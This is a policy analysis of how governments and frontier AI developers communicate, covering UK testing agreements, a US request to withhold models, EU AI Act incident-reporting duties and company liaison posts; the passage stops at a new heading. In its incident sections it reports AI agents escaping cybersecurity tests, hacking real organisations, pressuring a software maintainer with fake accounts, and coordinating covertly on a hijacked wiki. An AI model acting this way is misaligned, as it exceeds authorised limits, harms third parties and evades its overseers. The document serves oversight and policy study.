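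Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on 13 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Its main subject was public services. Anthropic said the two sides would explore how Claude could help people find government information and services online, and how the company could support innovation and economic development in Britain. IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* noted that the deal was part of the same plan under which the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

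The agreement with OpenAI followed in July. The longest passages of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) concern the use of AI in government and business, and infrastructure, including OpenAI's possible participation in AI Growth Zones, areas that the government has chosen for data centres. The last section, on security, says that OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce risks, and that this "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. The government's press release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, was firmer than the memorandum, saying that the deal "will also see OpenAI share more technical information" with the institute.

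Google DeepMind made the clearest commitment on access. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company provides UK AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchanges information on signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. The agreement lasts 36 months, until about December 2028. It does not define "priority", so Google DeepMind could argue that it had complied whether it gave the institute a model a month or a day before release, and with or without safeguards.

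The same memorandum covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer to departments, a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum, and early use of the company's scientific models by British researchers. UK AISI also has its own research agreement with Google DeepMind. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

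The OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreements are voluntary and not legally binding, and neither names a working contact on either side. The Google DeepMind text names only its signatories, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Neither is the right person to call about a failed test, and ministers also change. Kendall had already replaced Kyle when she signed, ten months after his agreement with Anthropic. The everyday contact has to be between the institute's technical teams and their counterparts at the companies, who can keep working together when the minister changes but have no published duty to respond.

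Combining safety with sales gives Britain leverage over AI companies. The government cannot force them to provide their models, but it runs a large public sector that they would like as a customer, and a company that values the whole relationship has more to lose by shutting out the testers. The risk is that the relationship also restrains the government. According to Anthropic, DSIT later chose the company to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for jobseekers. DSIT is therefore Anthropic's customer and also contains the institute that looks for dangerous flaws in the company's models.

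The agreements offer some protection against favouritism in purchasing. Google DeepMind's participation is to "neither advantage nor disadvantage" it in competitive processes, and DSIT says it intends to follow procurement law. Neither agreement has a similar clause to prevent the institute from softening a finding because the ministry depends on the supplier. An episode in the summer of 2026 suggests that the institute was willing to publish awkward findings anyway.

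### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests. Most of the public detail concerns Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The testers had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards disabled and with internet access. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm.

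The institute published an incident report on 4 August. On 23 October, it and Anthropic published separate inquiries into why the model had behaved as it did. The shared date suggests that the two had a working channel and could agree on when to publish while analysing the same failure separately.

The disclosure embarrassed both Anthropic and UK AISI. Anthropic's model had attempted an attack on a third party, and UK AISI had deliberately given the model an internet connection, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. The institute has since changed its test environment. Because both were embarrassed, disclosure was probably easier than if only Anthropic had been at fault, so the case is moderate evidence of the institute's independence. It is stronger evidence that Britain had deep access, since an American company had let a foreign government run one of its most capable models without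 cyber safeguards.

### The American request of September 2026

Anthropic launched its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given it to UK AISI for testing before release, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

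The explanation emerged on 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from ONCD, the White House's cyber policy office. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

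The senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. If a new model can find weaknesses in widely used software, each additional organisation that holds it increases the risk of theft or misuse, and the government would like time to repair its own systems first. The official also gave the companies' being American as a reason, and said the administration had followed the same policy with "every new frontier model".

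The phrase "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's record of testing Anthropic's models before release. The official may have meant only that the Americans went first, which would still have let the British test before release if enough time remained. If a company allowed three weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, a two-week American review would leave Britain one week, while a three-week review would mean Britain could test the model only after its release.

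Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. The company said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not respond to either outlet. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

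The effect on other models is less clear. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to these releases but received no confirmation from either company. Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only model that the press reports clearly identify as withheld.

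On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary of the story, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes for the reversal. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If the Telegraph was right, the interruption lasted around 40 days, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

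UK AISI's work supports the report. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the institute published on 2 December 2026, draws on its pre-deployment testing, including of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. So Anthropic was again giving the institute unreleased models within two months of the reported reversal. American agencies may still have tested Mythos 5.2 first, because the reversal, as reported, let companies share models with Britain early but did not promise Britain equal treatment.

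### Australia, Japan and the Paris Call

Other governments have also sought agreements, though with less technical capacity to support them. The Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, under which both will work towards the goals of Australia's national AI plan, which are to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. As in Britain, a single document covers both economic aims and safety.

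Australia was still setting up its AI Safety Institute in May 2026, when it signed a second agreement, this one with Britain. The two institutes aim to share expertise on new capabilities and risks and on how to test AI systems, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). This is an easy way for a country with a new institute to learn about frontier models. But Australia then relies on Britain's access to models as well as its own, and Britain will have no findings to share on a model that the US government withholds from it.

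Japan's arrangement centres on its safety institute. In October 2025, when Anthropic opened its Tokyo office, the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with the company on evaluation methods. Such an agreement gives Anthropic's staff a counterpart with relevant expertise and, unlike the British memoranda, does not mix testing with sales, but it also gives Japan less to bargain with.

A government without such an arrangement can try to reach a chief executive through its political leaders. European leaders met Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, days after an American export control order led Anthropic to suspend its newest models for all customers. They did not discuss the order and the meeting was inconclusive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence and security think tank RUSI.

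Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate".

The alerts are the useful addition, because the British agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not provide for urgent warnings. In principle, a company that discovers its model has attacked outside systems would tell several governments, not only the one it has the best relationship with. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines, so a signatory could send an alert after a month without breaking any rule. It also has nothing like the timed tests of the Budapest Convention's police network. The United States and Google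 did not sign, so the alerts may not cover incidents known only to American agencies or to Google DeepMind.

### How reliable a channel can be without developers at home

Britain was well placed to keep a reliable channel to developers based abroad. It had money, respected testers, a close ally in Washington and goodwill from the companies. Yet a request from one White House office was enough to interrupt the channel. It was restored quickly, but according to the Telegraph this took lobbying by a minister. A country with less influence in Washington might have waited much longer.

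Whether Britain has a frontier developer of its own is debatable. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but DSIT's agreement is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Politico's report of the request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Butcher includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models UK AISI could test again. If Butcher is right, Google DeepMind's London headquarters did little to protect Britain from a decision in Washington.

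The companies had little reason to resist. The export control order of June 2026 had barred every foreign national, on its face including British officials, from Anthropic's two newest models. The order showed that the administration could compel what it had so far only requested. By July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

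RUSI, writing before the September request, blames part of this weakness on the lack of a common standard. Each developer negotiates access alone, so a government can press one at a time, and a company already in conflict with Washington has little leverage to refuse. RUSI wants shared rules on who gets access, when and for what purpose. It concedes that a standard would not remove the pressure, but thinks it would make companies better able to resist. A rule that guaranteed allied testers a fixed number of days before release could have helped in September, but only if Anthropic had been willing to cite it against its own government.

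A British law requiring access would face the same difficulty. Companies that refuse are usually fined or excluded from the market, but Mythos 5.1 was not offered to British customers anyway. RUSI also observes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A legal duty might therefore secure minimum access but make companies less willing to share prototypes and known weaknesses, which have been among the most useful things they give government testers.

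Britain could also reduce its dependence on American companies. A group of firms including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, according to RUSI. The government could visit that model's developer without asking the US government, but would learn nothing there about OpenAI's next model. Testers need no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but they normally get access only when everyone else does.

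A smaller change would be to add terms to the agreements on what a company should do if another government tells it to withhold a model. Neither the OpenAI nor the Google DeepMind memorandum covers this. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court against certain government orders affecting its services there, according to RUSI. A developer may be unwilling to promise Britain as much over an unreleased model, but it could at least agree to tell UK AISI promptly about any such request. Ministers could then raise the matter with Washington before the model's release.

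## Contacts required by law: the European Union and American states

Unlike Britain's voluntary arrangements, a legal duty sets out who must report, what and by when, and officials can penalise a company that fails to report. It also stays in force when ministers or company policies change. But it sets only a minimum, which a company's lawyers can interpret narrowly.

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring such contacts by law, through the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers AI products and the general-purpose models behind them. California's narrower law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

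### What a developer owes the AI Office

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

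Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a model on the European market. The AI Office can then raise any compliance question with the representative instead of, or as well as, the developer. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and hands it over when the office gives a reason for asking. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

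The representative can be a subsidiary or an outside firm. Mätzler, who wrote *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, is a partner in a firm that represents model providers. Such a firm can find a document or pass on a question, but it would have to ask the developer's engineers how an agent got out of a test environment.

If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking its obligations, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This rule makes it more independent than an ordinary company liaison, though a firm that depends on developers' fees may be reluctant to look closely for violations.

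Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, this duty applies when they know they are developing such a model. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model during training, whereas CAISI and UK AISI rely on the company choosing to tell them. Article 53 adds a general duty to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

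Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act does not set a deadline in days for these reports.

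### Deadlines and access under the Code of Practice

The number of days comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Depending on the harm, a signatory has between two and 15 days to make a first report after it learns that its model was involved in an incident. If it never learns this, no deadline applies. After the first report, it updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*).

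The Code gives the AI Office more access to documents than to models. A signatory must send the office its safety framework, which is its plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, within five business days of confirming it. It must also send a report on each new systemic-risk model by the time it releases the model in the EU, though in some cases it can take up to 15 business days longer. The office may therefore get its first full account of a model's risks on the day the model is released, and the company does not have to wait for the office's opinion before releasing it.

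The AI Office's power to require access to a model comes from the Act, and until August 2026 it had to rely on companies to offer access voluntarily. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that OpenAI had proactively offered access, while talks with Anthropic were good but had not reached that stage, according to BlockPort's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, Agence Europe reported.

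Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

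### How the AI Office organises its side

The Act gives developers an office to contact but no named officer. Most routine business takes place in what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which AI Office staff ask a provider how it assesses and reduces risks. The Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. It planned to intensify them after August. The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses how to apply the Code with companies that have signed it.

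The AI Office is large for a government AI body, but only some of its staff deal with frontier models. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Just before enforcement began, Fortune (2026) reported that 38 more people would start monitoring AI companies. Even if all of them joined the safety staff, the total of 78 would be about half the 160 supervisors that the think tank Pour Demain recommended for 2030. Pour Demain's report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, also found the office's projected budget inadequate.

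Some of the office's channels do not depend on the developer. According to Mätzler, it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. During an investigation, the Commission can interview a developer's employees. Wasil, Smith and colleagues proposed similar interviews for the United States, but theirs would take place regularly, before anyone suspected a breach.

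A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the European Commission. In November the office briefed a separate advisory forum of companies and civil society groups on its enforcement work and on recent incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

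### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three organisations during tests. Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission privately before going public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office could not fine anyone until 2 August, so fear of an immediate penalty does not explain why the companies told the Commission, although both knew that the powers were coming.

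On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and developers of systemic-risk models had to answer more of them. Virkkunen later said one topic was whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

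The AI Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the incidents themselves, after judging the documents both had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates these requests to October, which would make them a second round after the August questions.

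Meanwhile, outside researchers had found two more incidents. In one, OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had acted in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

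The other incident involved RubyGems, an online software registry. The researchers said OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face incident but not on the RubyGems one. News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that Regnier confirmed a report had arrived but refused to say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that the company did not report the incident. OpenAI might have sent an informal account that only one of the outlets counted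 as a report, but neither suggests this.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident appears to be the worst of OpenAI's known cases. The Act allows that reading. The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm, and nobody has shown that the wiki agents caused measurable damage. A company could therefore find its agents secretly coordinating on someone else's website and reasonably conclude that it had no deadline for reporting it.

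On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc's account of the story, the investigations could open as early as December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. By then, more than three months had passed since the first formal requests and more than four since the companies' private warnings.

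### Does the Act cover a model still under test?

Both sets of break-ins happened during tests, which creates a legal difficulty for the Commission. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and in October several lawyers argued that this exemption covered the incidents. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. If the exemption covers that model, OpenAI may also have no duty to report what the model did.

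The exemption has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but this may not apply to the break-in, even though it happened at a real company. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI did not intend its models to attack Hugging Face.

A better argument is that one of the other models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, as DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, pointed out. A developer that has put a model on the market must assess its risks and report serious incidents, and it would be odd if those duties lapsed whenever the developer tested the model. For Anthropic, the answer may depend largely on whether the Claude models in its tests were already on sale.

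Bloomberg's sources described a third route, in which the incidents would count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then treat a leaky test environment as evidence of how a company manages risk in general. The Code supports this approach because its signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to activities the Act excludes.

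*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. The possible gap concerns the newest models, which developers often test with safeguards switched off before any customer has used them. Herbosch sits on the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office.

### California, New York and Illinois

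California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it has released the model. These companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

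The law sets a high threshold for what counts as an incident, though. The theft of a model, or loss of control over one, qualifies only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can qualify without hurting anyone, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face breach meets none of these conditions, since nobody was hurt and it began in a cybersecurity test. The wiki incident did not cause injury either.

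SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so competitors and journalists cannot use that law to obtain them. The Office of Emergency Services may still share the reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, less time than California allows. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. From 1 January 2027, developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department already sets the same deadline for banks and insurers to report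 cyber incidents.

| Rules | Incident | First report due within | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
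| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| California, SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

If a company learns in 2027 that it lost control of a model and that someone died as a result, but that the danger has passed, it has three days to tell New York, ten to tell the European Union and 15 to tell California. In practice, the company has to establish the facts by the shortest deadline, and its lawyers will want the later reports to match the first. Illinois legislators also considered bills on frontier AI in 2026, and every state that adds its own system gives companies another form and another office to deal with.

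California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. A company that follows the designated rule then also meets the state requirement.

The Trump administration has tried to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, so developers cannot safely ignore the state deadlines in the meantime.

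### Whether a duty makes companies more guarded

The clearest advantage of a legal duty is that it applies to every company. Until May 2026, CAISI had announced agreements with only two frontier developers, whereas the AI Office put questions to more than 30 companies within a month of gaining its powers. A duty also covers companies that would not have volunteered. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI announced one in September 2026, after outsiders had exposed the wiki and RubyGems incidents, though the publicity may have done more than the law to bring that about.

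Companies have an alternative to reporting to governments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they had put this into practice. Under this agreement, a government would learn of an incident only if a member chose to pass it on.

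The case against legal duties is that they limit what a company is willing to say, as RUSI's remark about the AI Office suggests. The Commission can fine a provider for supplying incomplete information, so a prudent company will have lawyers check every answer. Such checks would have made CAISI's quick exchange with OpenAI over ChatGPT Agent harder.

The European record so far supports this argument only modestly. OpenAI and Anthropic warned the Commission early and handed over documents without a formal demand, and OpenAI offered access to a model before anyone could compel it to. Most of the signs of caution, such as the missing RubyGems report, date from after August 2026, but that is also when the incidents were discovered and when much of the press attention came. OpenAI might also have kept quiet about RubyGems under a purely voluntary system.

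*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the policy goal and the means of enforcement as separate choices in the design of a reporting system. If the goal is to hold companies responsible, fines and fixed deadlines make sense. If it is to learn from near misses such as the wiki, the people who report need some assurance that they will not suffer for it. American aviation assigns these goals to separate agencies. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalise pilots, has committed not to use them for enforcement except in cases of accidents or crimes.

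The AI Office both receives incident reports and investigates developers. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing protects developers less than a firewall between the two jobs would, because the office can still open an investigation based on a report. A developer deciding whether to report a borderline incident has to weigh that risk against the chance that someone outside the company will find the incident first, as happened to OpenAI twice in September.

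## Who answers for the companies

A company that has to report an incident, or has agreed to let officials test a model, needs people who can speak for it and know what the model did. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ national security policy staff for this. Each also has a unit that sells to government and engineers who work alongside government customers.

In 2024 one job at OpenAI included much of this work. Katrina Mulligan led both "national security policy and partnerships" after more than 15 years in senior posts at the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council, according to Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan*. In 2025 the company launched OpenAI for Government, its unit for public-sector customers, and Mulligan went on to lead national security there, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*.

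Sasha Baker heads national security policy, which is part of a different department, Global Affairs. Baker had been the Pentagon's acting under secretary for policy and before that directed strategic planning at the National Security Council (Dickey Center's *Sasha Baker '05*). Three job advertisements show how OpenAI divided the work below the head of national security policy:

- OpenAI's *National Security Risk Mitigation Lead, Global Affairs*, from 2025, is for someone to run joint evaluations with government experts on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.
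- OpenAI's *Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy, Global Affairs* (2026) is for the person who deals with national AI institutes and outside evaluators.
- OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* is for a post that the company created in response to government orders for more national security testing and classified benchmarks.

OpenAI has also advertised for someone to cover state and local officials, in OpenAI's *National Security Lead, State and Local Government, Global Affairs*.

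Anthropic has recruited for similar work. It advertised for a *Technical Policy Lead, Government & Third-Party Safety Partnerships* to be the "primary operational point of contact" for CAISI, UK AISI and other safety organisations, and applications closed in January 2026. Its *National Security Policy Lead, Cyber* would be a day-to-day contact for senior cyber officials, and its *National Security Lead, Europe* would have a similar role with European security and intelligence agencies. An advertisement shows only that a company wanted to fill a post, not who got the job or whether the work turned out as described.

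Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI need people for this too, since all three have testing agreements with CAISI. Someone at each company has to provide the model, settle what the testers may do with it and take the results back to the engineers. Denmark and Britain have dealt with Microsoft's president and Google DeepMind's chief executive, but people of that rank do not handle everyday testing.

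### What a reciprocal contact needs

An arrangement is reciprocal if the company can give the official the same kind of help it gets from the government. To do that, the company needs a named counterpart who can commit the company and reach its technical staff, with cover outside office hours.

| Post | Government counterpart | What the holder controls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testing partnerships | CAISI and UK AISI | Daily coordination, and access to models under signed agreements |
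| Anthropic, cyber policy | Senior cyber policymakers and the agencies responsible for infrastructure sectors | Anthropic's external strategy on cyber policy |
| Anthropic, Europe | European security and intelligence agencies, none by name | Policy engagement, with support for sales |
| OpenAI, cyber evaluation | National security agencies, none by name | Relationships with the agencies, while technical teams often own the tests |
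| OpenAI, government cyber integration | NSA, CISA, Cyber Command, CAISI and others | Coordination among OpenAI's own teams |
| OpenAI, special programmes security | The security staff of classified customers | Security operations for classified work |

Anthropic's testing liaison role is the one that most clearly matches a government contact. CAISI is the industry's primary contact for testing, and the person in this role is Anthropic's primary contact for CAISI. Anthropic wanted someone who could talk credibly about evaluation methods and might have worked at CAISI or UK AISI. The liaison connects the government testers with Anthropic's alignment and safeguards teams and its Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities.

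The holder's authority is narrower. The job is to manage technical access under existing agreements and support the lawyers who negotiate new ones. If CAISI asked for a model version that its agreement did not cover, the holder would presumably have to ask someone else.

OpenAI was unusually frank about limits of this kind when it advertised for a Head of Government Cyber Integration. Product teams keep control of products, research and safety teams still measure capabilities and reduce risks, and lawyers still make legal judgments. The new head "owns coherence", which means knowing who is responsible for what, bringing those people together and escalating disputes. The head could be very useful to an official who does not know which of six departments to ask, but one of those departments would have to make any binding promise.

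The most formal contacts between government and companies deal with security paperwork. Agencies that give a company classified work want a security officer there to be responsible for it. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* position involves serving in such "customer-designated roles", and its *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* position includes liaison with government security representatives over clearances and facilities. The *Personnel Security Specialist* position covers clearance checks, visit requests and briefings. People in these jobs know exactly who their government counterparts are and what each side must do for the other, but they are the wrong people to ask about a new model's capabilities.

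Access to technical staff has a legal obstacle as well as an organisational one. Mulligan told a conference that roughly half of OpenAI's research team "aren't U.S. persons", ClearanceJobs reported. The US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, so OpenAI cannot rely on clearances alone to get secret warnings to its researchers. For unclassified discussions, Baker has brought OpenAI engineers to Congress, the White House and the Pentagon to explain the technology, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026).

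Cover outside office hours is the least visible of the four. None of the three Anthropic job advertisements mentions on-call duty, and neither do OpenAI's for the cyber evaluation and integration posts. The companies may well have a duty rota elsewhere, for example in their security teams, but an official with only the liaison's number might not reach it. Time zones widen the gap. Nine-to-five offices in San Francisco and Washington share five working hours a day, while those in San Francisco and London share none.

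### Engineers inside agencies and former officials outside them

Some company engineers work much closer to the government than any liaison does. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) said that engineers with security clearances would help the Pentagon use the company's models on classified systems, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that before the deal, OpenAI wanted such researchers to track how the military used the technology and advise on risks. Axios expected Pentagon officials to object that this gave a private company too much influence over critical government work.

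Anthropic has reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help the agency use the Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. The Financial Times reported this in June 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* summarised the story. Security Affairs' *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* noted that it is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations or only set up and adapt the model. Their work with the agency continued even while Anthropic was in open dispute with the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of.

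These engineers meet the requirement for technical knowledge better than anyone in the policy teams. But their job is to make a customer's system work, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling their own company what they see, so counting them as a channel for warnings would be a mistake.

Anthropic also has a council of former officials, which it announced in August 2025 with eleven members (Anthropic, 2025). They included two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting defence secretary. Other members were Dave Luber, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, who had each run the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. Reuters reported that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar body when the council started.

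The council advises Anthropic on finding useful applications and deepening partnerships. Its members can explain how an agency makes decisions, and can probably get officials to return a call. But the council has no counterpart in government and no stated power to make commitments for Anthropic, and the company gave it no role in handling incidents.

### From the engineer to the official

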